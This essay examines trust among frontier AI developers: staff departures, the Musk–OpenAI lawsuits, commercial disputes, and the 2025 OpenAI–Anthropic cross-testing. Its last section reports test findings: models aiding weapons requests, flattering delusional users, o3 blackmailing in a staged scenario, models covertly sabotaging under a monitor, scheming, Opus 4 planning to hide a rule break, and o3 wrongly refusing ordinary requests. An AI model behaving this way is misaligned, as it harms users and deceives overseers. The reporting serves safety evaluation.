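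The two sides disagree about whether safety was involved in Altman's dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. OpenAI pointed to a review that the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, and that the dismissal hadn't arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. These accounts are partly compatible, because directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them don't know how safe his products are, even if no particular product worries them.

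Sutskever testified about the crisis in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit. His memo to the independent directors had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", relying heavily on what Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had told him. He also testified that in the days after the dismissal the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He opposed it, and it did not happen. If his recollection is right, some directors had more confidence in people who had left OpenAI three years earlier than in the chief executive they had just dismissed.

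The employees' letter is weaker evidence in Altman's favor than it seems. Hundreds of people who worked for him wanted him back, but they were also about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and would have lost the sale if the company had collapsed. The signatures alone don't show whether they had confidence in Altman or were worried about their savings.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

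Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Murati left that September. Neither publicly accused the company of anything, and Altman thanked both. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to work only on building a safe superintelligence, without short-term commercial pressure. Murati said she wanted time for her own exploration, and in February 2025 she launched Thinking Machines.

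Sutskever's farewell gives no hint of the accusations in his memo. Polite departures are therefore weak evidence that people leaving a company still have confidence in its leaders.

Some co-founders of breakaway companies have since left them. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, went to Meta in 2025, and two of Thinking Machines' co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

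### Safety staff who moved or quit

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 had the clearest stated connection to safety. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, so Leike's complaint raised the question of whether the company kept its word, which matters more to a rival than most of the quarrels between founders.

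John Schulman, another co-founder, followed Leike to Anthropic that August, leaving OpenAI with three of its 11 original founders (Fortune, 2024). Schulman wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but he said OpenAI's leaders had supported that work. Within six months he had moved to Thinking Machines. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026, according to Fortune. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* had three authors, all then at OpenAI. One of them, Amanda Askell, later joined Anthropic, and another, Miles Brundage, left in 2024 to work on AI policy independently.

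Daniel Kokotajlo, now at AI Futures, left OpenAI's governance team in 2024, saying that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AGI approached. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. An employee who only wanted a better-paid job would have had no reason to refuse.

Anthropic has lost staff over safety too. A safety researcher left earlier in 2026 to take up poetry, warning that the world was in peril. In September Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Newsit's *Σάλος με παραίτηση ερευνητή από την Anthropic*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that he had moved from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He still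 thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but he had come to believe that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understand it but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. By his account, many OpenAI staff underrate the danger, which would raise T in the earlier matrix, while Anthropic staff might prefer mutual care but don't expect it.

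Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day but stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He and Coxon disagree more about whether it helps to keep working at Anthropic than about the facts.

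### Figures on movement between companies

The best-known figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which counted how many people hired at least two years earlier had stayed for two years. SignalFire also reports that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. Its data came from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. It left out xAI, which was too new, and could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of Meta.

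SignalFire (2026) didn't update these figures by company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer ones from Zeki Data, a British firm. Zeki used public information from August 2026 on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, excluding managers and executives.

| Company | Share staying two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki, 2026) |
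|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in early 2023 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 |

Fast-growing companies can have a high ratio of hires to departures even if people leave them at an ordinary rate. Zeki puts average annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If those rates held in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7% of the staff it began the year with and OpenAI about 21%, so OpenAI was still losing people at roughly three times Anthropic's rate.

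The eight-to-one ratio is harder to interpret because SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted for company size. Suppose OpenAI had 3,000 engineers and Anthropic had 1,000, and that 80 moved from OpenAI to Anthropic while 10 moved the other way. An OpenAI engineer would then have been only 2.7 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer.

Direct moves between OpenAI and Anthropic are also a small part of their recruitment. In 2026, the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer listed each company's main sources of hires. Google and Meta came first and second on both lists, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the other's.

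### What a departure says about a company's leaders

Most moves are probably weak evidence about trust. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people had left recently for reasons including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Others disliked being asked to build products when they had joined to do open-ended research. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's share suggests that many of them weren't choosing mainly by how careful a company was, since Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown.

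Companies also hold on to researchers with very high pay and strict noncompete clauses, which forbid staff to join a rival for a time (Fortune, 2025). When Meta tried to hire Anthropic's researchers in 2025, Amodei refused to match its offers and said that people were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. They may have stayed out of loyalty to Anthropic's mission, but its shares were also becoming much more valuable. Anthropic's flotation in November will help to distinguish these explanations, because employees who stayed for the shares can leave once they are free to sell.

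Senior people who left and gave a reason provide better evidence. Amodei says he didn't trust OpenAI's leaders, and the old board, Leike and Kokotajlo each complained about the company's candour or priorities. They had worked closely with its leaders, and Kokotajlo, at least, stood to lose by speaking. But they were mostly judging how OpenAI treated its own staff, directors and safety teams, and a company can break internal promises yet keep an agreement with a rival that is monitoring it. A company that treats its own people well can also let a rival down, as in the earlier example of a board that overruled its chief executive's promise to a friend.

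Coxon's resignation doesn't fit this reading well. He believed that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but he left because he thought sincerity was not enough given the race, so more confidence in Amodei would not have kept him there.

### What former colleagues can tell a rival

A company that hires from a competitor learns about the competitor's leaders from an unrepresentative group. Suppose 900 of a company's 1,000 employees think its leaders keep their word and 100 don't. In one year, 2% of the first group and 20% of the second join a rival. The rival then hears a bad report from 20 of its 38 new recruits, although nine in ten of the company's employees would have given a good one.

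The new recruits also have reasons to think badly of the company they left, since they have to justify the move to themselves and usually own shares in the new employer. Other former employees say too little, in some cases because they could lose money by speaking. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he was embarrassed it existed, and the company released former staff from it.

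When staff move mostly in one direction, the company they join learns more about the company they left than the reverse. If SignalFire's ratios are even roughly right, Anthropic employs many people who know how OpenAI and DeepMind work, while those companies employ few who know how Anthropic works. Cooperation needs trust in both directions, but OpenAI would have to judge Anthropic largely from its public conduct and from the occasional person, like Coxon, who has worked at both and publicly criticises both.

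Inside knowledge also goes out of date. OpenAI has a different board from the one Amodei knew, and most of its founders have left. In August 2026 Hassabis handed daily control of DeepMind to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, so a former colleague's opinion of Hassabis is now a weaker guide to what DeepMind will do.

Former colleagues are more reliable on specific facts, such as whether a company ran a test or gave its safety team computing power as promised, than on a leader's character. A rival can compare several people's accounts of an event, and someone who changed jobs for money has no obvious reason to claim falsely that a test was skipped. None of the public disputes shows a company becoming more willing to slow down because someone who used to work for a competitor vouched for it, though such conversations would probably stay private.

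There is a little evidence that people with experience of several companies think cooperation is possible. Coxon, who told readers that Anthropic's staff expect nobody else to act responsibly, was still hopeful that the American companies could agree on pace, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made a deal more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes him as saying that this might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Schulman, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and now competes with both, prefers voluntary mechanisms for slowing down.

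## Lawsuits, accusations and refusals to deal

Most people who leave a frontier developer do so quietly, but the companies themselves have become less restrained. Since 2024 they have sued one another, traded insults and blocked rivals from using their models. These conflicts do not necessarily rule out cooperation. A developer might accuse a rival of poaching customers, lying, seizing control of a company or endangering the public, and only some of these accusations would help predict whether the rival will hold back when others do.

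The three main lawsuits between frontier developers all set Elon Musk or his companies against OpenAI. They concern OpenAI's origins as a charity, its hiring of xAI's engineers and its deal with Apple.

### Musk's claims and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He sued in February 2024, dropped that suit in June, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports his central charge that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" and enriched themselves by giving it a for-profit arm. He also accused Microsoft of helping them through its investments. He wanted the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion back to its non-profit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts the sum at $150 billion.

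OpenAI answered that its non-profit foundation was still in charge, that Musk's donations had come with no commitment that it would stay a non-profit, and that he had also pushed for a for-profit company. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the conversion. In January 2026 she said a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI wouldn't convert, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

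By then OpenAI had countersued. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) alleges that Musk pledged $1 billion, offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, and never came close to paying what he had promised. It says he knew about the for-profit arm before its launch in 2019, turned down shares in it and raised no objection. It also alleges that he arranged for OpenAI's engineers to work temporarily at Tesla and then hired one of them away. After ChatGPT succeeded, OpenAI says, Musk set out to damage the company through press attacks, posts to more than 200 million followers, a demand for company records under a false pretext, and a "sham bid" for its assets. MooseJawToday reports that Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion in February 2025.

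Judge Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk go ahead in August 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). Musk and xAI formally denied the main allegations a year later.

Each side accuses the other of breaking a promise it made when they were partners, which makes the dispute more relevant to a safety agreement than most commercial quarrels. But the founders never wrote the promise down in a form that both sides accept. Rivals who agreed on a pause could avoid some of this trouble by writing down exactly what each must do and for how long.

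### What witnesses said about honesty

The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes the central dispute as whether either man would put safety ahead of money and control.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was "completely trustworthy". Altman said he believed so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and accepted that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar. Molo also asked whether he was always truthful. Few honest people could say yes, and Altman said he was sure there had been occasions when he wasn't, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

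Former director Helen Toner testified that the board dismissed Altman in 2023 for a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than for any single act. Sutskever, also a former director, said he later backed Altman's return because he wanted to save the company (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman attributed the board's complaints to "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to KVIA.

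Toner's point about oversight matters most to a rival. Outside assessors can confirm that each developer is keeping its word only if every chief executive tolerates scrutiny, and in Toner's experience Altman did not. But she left the board in 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced most of its members. Assessors with direct access to staff and records would also rely less on Altman's word than the directors did.

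OpenAI's side argued that Musk wanted sole control. Altman testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Altman called Musk "fairly mercurial" and said that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions that weren't obvious to others. Sutskever, who had admired Musk, said his push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive". Musk's hostility towards OpenAI had also apparently brought him closer to another rival, Mark Zuckerberg, and the evidence included text messages in which the two discussed buying OpenAI together.

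Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay and O'Brien that the trial was "not looking good for any of them". Rival executives may have learned less from it than the public did, because Anthropic's leaders had worked with Altman for years, and Musk and Altman already had very low opinions of each other.

### The verdict and what remains

On 18 May, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and said substantial evidence supported it.

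William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, said the jury had confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said nobody following the case in detail could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. Both went beyond what the jury decided. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a lawyers' review of the case, explains that jurors who found the claims late skipped the other questions, as the verdict form instructed. They never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a promise or why Musk had sued.

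Musk said he would appeal. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, because he normally could not appeal until she had dealt with the whole case. According to Mondaq's review, as of 10 August she had not granted the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal.

The rest of the case is mainly about competition law. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing competitors and by making exclusive deals over technology and computing power. The judge has expressed doubt about these claims because AI companies compete fiercely, but she asked for fuller arguments before ruling. In July she also appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle everything still open, including OpenAI's counterclaims. If mediation fails, he will help her manage the remaining litigation.

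### xAI's own suits

xAI sued OpenAI in 2025 for stealing trade secrets, including information about its data centres, through targeted hiring of its staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). It had already rewritten its complaint once, and Lin did not allow another attempt, as Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports. xAI has appealed.

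OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million towards its legal fees, but Lin refused on 30 September. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports that she thought xAI's allegations had fallen short but weren't "objectively specious". So the court found no adequate case that OpenAI had knowingly used xAI's secrets, but it did not treat the accusation as made in bad faith.

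If proven, the accusation could matter for safety cooperation, because developers that test each other's models see confidential material, and a company that used stolen secrets might also misuse what its testers saw. But Lin's finding gives OpenAI's other rivals no reason to trust it less.

In the third case, xAI and Musk's social media company, X Corp, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas on 25 August 2025, arguing that Apple's integration of ChatGPT into the iPhone's software shut out competitors such as Grok. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, leaving OpenAI as the only defendant. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that the judge has set a jury trial of three or four days for 15 March 2027. OpenAI has asked him to rule in its favour without a trial, on the grounds that the arrangement isn't exclusive. The plaintiffs reply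 that exclusivity is a question of fact for the jury (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix iPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). The outcome will reveal almost nothing about how carefully OpenAI builds its chatbot, because the case is about how the company sells it.

### Advertisements, military contracts and campaign money

OpenAI and Anthropic quarrelled publicly in early 2026, though they have not fought in court. In February, as OpenAI prepared to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in which a chatbot interrupted personal advice to promote products. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising, arguing that people tell an assistant private things and that advertisers would give it a reason to steer them. Altman wrote on X that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI had ruled out advertisements of that kind. He added that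 Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people and wanted to control how others used AI.

The dispute over military contracts was more serious. The Decoder reports that on 27 February the Pentagon said it planned to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, Altman announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

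Amodei wrote to his staff that evening, calling OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies" (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that only one company had signed because OpenAI "cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses" (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal*). After the memo leaked, several people who had sympathised with Anthropic criticised it, and Amodei apologised, Fortune reported on 6 March.

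Altman said OpenAI had the same limits as Anthropic and had persuaded the Pentagon to accept them. According to him, the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and he had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms. OpenAI also publicly opposed the supply chain label. Within days it tightened the contract's wording, and Altman conceded that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

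If Amodei was right, Anthropic kept a limit and lost the customer to OpenAI, which dropped the limit. This is the outcome that a careful company in the assurance game fears. If Altman was right, both companies kept the limit and OpenAI negotiated better. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right because the contract covers classified work, and whether the limits hold depends on details such as who decides that a use counts as surveillance. Anthropic's refusal is firmer evidence because the company risked its government business to keep a promise, which a company that cared only about revenue would have been unlikely to do.

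The two companies' leaders have also funded opposing political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulating AI. Greg Brockman is among the main donors to Leading the Future, which opposes many of the state laws these candidates support and prefers a single, lighter national framework. Supporters of Public First Action say lighter rules would leave dangers unchecked, while supporters of Leading the Future say stricter ones would slow American companies as Chinese ones continue. If developers hope that law will make trust less necessary, a rival's spending to influence the law is a better guide to its intentions than its opinion of anyone's advertisements. It still isn't conclusive, since a company could sincerely oppose a bill and keep an agreement it had signed.

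### Cutting off access, and copying through access

Developers sell access to their models to almost anyone, including competitors, but they sometimes withdraw it. On 1 August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard practice and called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Six months later, Altman was still objecting to the block in his response to the Super Bowl commercials.

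Other cut-offs have followed acquisitions or reports of them. In June 2025 Anthropic reduced the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. In August 2026 OpenAI similarly decided to restrict access for Cursor, another coding company, after SpaceX bought it. SpaceX also owns xAI, so OpenAI would otherwise have been supplying a company owned by a competitor it was facing in court.

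These decisions are consistent with ordinary commercial caution, since few companies willingly help a competitor. Anthropic's exception for safety evaluation shows that a company can refuse to help a rival build products while still letting it test for dangers. But the exception depends on telling the two uses apart, which can be difficult. A tester who sends a model 10,000 difficult questions to find its weaknesses also collects 10,000 answers that could be used to train another model.

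Accusations of distillation bear on cooperation between developers, and most of the public ones have concerned Chinese companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American developers have been slower to accuse one another, but in April an OpenAI lawyer asked Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," he answered, and then said that xAI had "partly" done so, according to TechRound. He later said it was standard practice to use other AI systems to validate one's own. LatestLY calls the testimony a rare public confirmation that prominent American rivals distill each other's models.

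Validation can mean only comparing answers, which is milder than training on them, so the extent of xAI's copying remains unclear. Musk defended the practice by arguing that everyone does it, not that it was harmless or that OpenAI had allowed it. This suggests that he expects almost no restraint from his rivals. A company that thinks this way about copying may also excuse skipping tests on the grounds that everyone does it, although it might consider skipping tests much more dangerous.

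### Which disputes bear on a safety agreement

Sorting the disputes by subject separates the few that concern safety from the many that don't.

| Dispute | Main subject | Bearing on whether a rival would keep a safety agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders stole a charity | Control of the company, personal honesty | Some: the parties dispute a founding promise, but no court has ruled on it |
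| Former directors' testimony about Altman | Personal honesty | Some: it concerns how he treats people who oversee him |
| Musk's remaining competition claims, and the Apple case | Commercial conduct | Little |
| OpenAI's counterclaims | Commercial conduct | Little, apart from the unpaid pledge |
| xAI's trade-secret suit | Commercial conduct | Some if proved, but the court dismissed it |
| Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials | Commercial conduct, personal honesty | Little |
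| The Pentagon contracts | Safety conduct, personal honesty | Most: it concerns whether a company keeps a limit that costs it a customer |
| Rival political spending | Safety conduct | Some: it concerns the laws that could replace trust |
| Cut-offs of OpenAI, Windsurf and Cursor | Commercial conduct | Little while access for safety testing continues |
| Distillation | Commercial conduct | Some: joint testing gives rivals the access that distillation needs |

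Accusations of dishonesty usually accompany another kind of dispute, so several cases belong under two headings. Competitors have strong reasons to accuse each other whether or not the accusations are true, so an accusation should only slightly change an observer's estimate of the accused company's trustworthiness. Suppose an executive thinks a rival is 60% likely to be trustworthy. Suppose also that the chance of a competitor publicly accusing a company of dishonesty in a given year is 60% if the company is trustworthy and 80% if it isn't. An accusation should then lower the executive's estimate only from 60% to about 53%.

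Suppose an outside inspector reports that the rival skipped a test it had promised to run. If 5% of trustworthy companies and half of untrustworthy ones would get such a report, the estimated probability that the rival is trustworthy should fall to about 13%. These figures are invented, but by this reasoning one well-documented breach could matter more than years of insults.

### Companies that fought and cooperated at the same time

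Companies that share a dispute have often gone on cooperating.

| Period | Dispute | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic blocks OpenAI's use of Claude | OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of safety tests on each other's models |
| February to April 2026 | Commercials, the Pentagon memo, rival campaign money | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work together against distillation |
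| July 2026 | A judge sends Musk's case against OpenAI to mediation | Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist sign the same open letter on pacing |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pursues xAI for legal fees, and xAI presses on with its Texas case | Altman and Musk both endorse Amodei's call to pace development |

The August 2025 example is the clearest because the same two companies published jointly only about a month after the cut-off. They had done most of the testing before the cut-off, but they could have cancelled publication and did not. Open hostility therefore does not rule out all cooperation.

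The other examples are weaker. LatestLY reports that the three companies work against distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This work protects each of them from outsiders and requires none of them to give up an advantage. Signing a letter or endorsing a proposal requires even less of them. Musk also had more lawsuits against OpenAI than anyone else, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt that his endorsement meant much.

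Hostility might still make costly cooperation harder. In the earlier example, a company that especially hated losing to its rival had to be 80% confident, rather than 67%, that the rival would take care before it would do so itself. These episodes don't test that prediction, because none required a company to delay a model and trust an opponent to do the same.

Lawsuits can also obstruct cooperation between people who have nothing against each other. Musk's case put hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes before the court, including Brockman's diaries. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to warn xAI about a dangerous weakness would now probably have to ask a lawyer first, and a lawyer preparing for trial in March would have good reason to advise against putting the warning in writing.

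## Testing each other's models and sharing safety information

On 27 August 2025, despite their quarrel over access to Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. Their reports are still the most detailed public accounts of rival frontier developers cooperating on safety. Each company chose its own tests and wrote its own report, so neither account is independent.

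### What access each company gave

The testing took place in June and early July. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were general-purpose models, while o3 and o4-mini were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Each company ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

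All six models were already on sale, and the testers reached them through an API, the paid connection that lets a customer's software send questions to a model. The testers' only special treatment was that each company relaxed some of its external safety filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. With those filters fully on, the testers would have learned less about the models themselves. Neither company said exactly which filters it relaxed, and both left their models' trained refusals in place.

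Anthropic gave OpenAI slightly more access than it received. OpenAI could read the reasoning Claude wrote before answering, and it quoted passages in its report, while Anthropic couldn't run tests that depended on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. However, paying customers could already see much of Claude's reasoning.

### What Anthropic reported about OpenAI's models

Anthropic tested what harm a model would do, or help a user do, if given the chance. For the largest test, its researchers built an automated auditor from a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. Starting from 250 prompts, the auditor invented situations and held long conversations with each model, playing the user. Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, normally without being told which model had produced them.

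GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did badly on misuse. When their standing instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed help with improvised bombs, attacks on sporting events and shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web. In most cases a simple request was enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it often gave less help and needed a more elaborate pretext. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. However, o3's caution also led it to wrongly refuse requests in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

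Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Some encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. Even o3 did so in one conversation, accepting a cancer patient's increasingly implausible story that an oncologist was poisoning them.

In a staged scenario that gave models the chance to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models, so their rates aren't comparable with the other models' rates. In another test, SHADE-Arena, each model had to finish an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one, with a second model watching for signs of sabotage. The Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their own software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning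 between turns.

Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini overall to be "aligned as well or better than our own models". Its detailed findings support this better for o3 than for o4-mini, which it described in the same report as worse than Claude on many measures, including misuse.

### What OpenAI reported about Claude

OpenAI tested whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them, whether it resists jailbreaks (tricks for getting forbidden answers), how often it makes up facts, and whether it schemes.

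| Test | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| Jailbreaks | Put 60 forbidden requests to each model, in about 20 disguises each | Both companies' reasoning models mostly resisted; Claude was weakest when the request was phrased as a question about the past |
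| Staying in role | Told the model to tutor a maths student without giving the answer, then pressed it for the answer | o3 and o4-mini did very well; Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with it |
| Facts, without web access | Asked for details about real people and for short factual answers | Claude refused up to 70% of the time; o3 answered more often and made more errors |
| Scheming | Ran 13 staged situations 100 times each, including one in which the model could gain by breaking a promise to a supervisor | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least on average; there was almost no difference between the two companies |

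The results on factual questions show how much a comparison depends on what the tester values. On questions about people, Claude rarely gave false information, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers. On short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Claude's frequent refusals therefore reduced its errors without making it more reliable when it did answer. OpenAI interpreted the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their own uncertainty, but said that so many refusals made them less useful.

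### Limits that both companies admitted

Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. Each had built its tests around its own products. Anthropic's main test used a text-only way of calling tools that suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with it in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming tests to catch its own smaller reasoning models. Its tests of conflicting instructions replayed conversations in which particular OpenAI models had failed, so they might have missed weaknesses in Claude. Some models also recognised that they were being tested, which may have changed their behaviour.

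A company can also grade a rival unfairly, deliberately or not. OpenAI's automatic grader rated OpenAI's reasoning models as better than Claude at resisting jailbreaks. After reading many of the supposed failures by hand, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the lead came from the grader's errors, and they said so in the report when they could have published the flattering figure uncorrected.

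Companies that test each other's models may go easy on each other, since each holds embarrassing results about the other. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged findings before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, which also gave each a chance to object. The published reports are courteous but include unflattering findings. Anthropic reported that GPT-4.1 had given details on how to weaponise anthrax, and OpenAI published reasoning in which Opus 4 planned how to avoid admitting that it had broken a rule. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies left out anything worse.

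### What each side risked

The clearest risk was bad publicity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* carried a headline about models that helped to plan terrorist attacks and attempted blackmail. It named both companies, so neither gained much of an advantage over the other. By the time readers saw the results, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, and both companies pointed to improvements in their newer models.

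Distillation was a smaller risk. Anthropic's main test used about 1,000 conversations with 16 replies each from the tested model and 250 with 40 replies each. If those figures are for each model, Anthropic collected about 26,000 replies from each OpenAI model, or 104,000 from all four. That is less than 1% of the number it accused the three Chinese companies of collecting from Claude.

Neither company gave the other unreleased models, training data or models' internal parameters, and neither gained the power to delay the other's launches. Between the testing and publishing the results, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

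A company can do much of this testing without its rivals' permission. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models in simulated scenarios, including models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The joint exercise mainly added relaxed filters and a chance to see the results before publication, so it required only a little trust.

The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how little trust is needed. Suppose a company gains 2 by matching an honest tester instead of exploiting one, and loses 0.5 if it opens its model to a rival that abuses the access. The trust threshold is then 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.20. If the company instead shared an unreleased model, a dishonest rival could learn months early what the model could do, which might raise the loss to 4 and the threshold to 0.67. The numbers are invented, but the second kind of test would need much more trust than the first.

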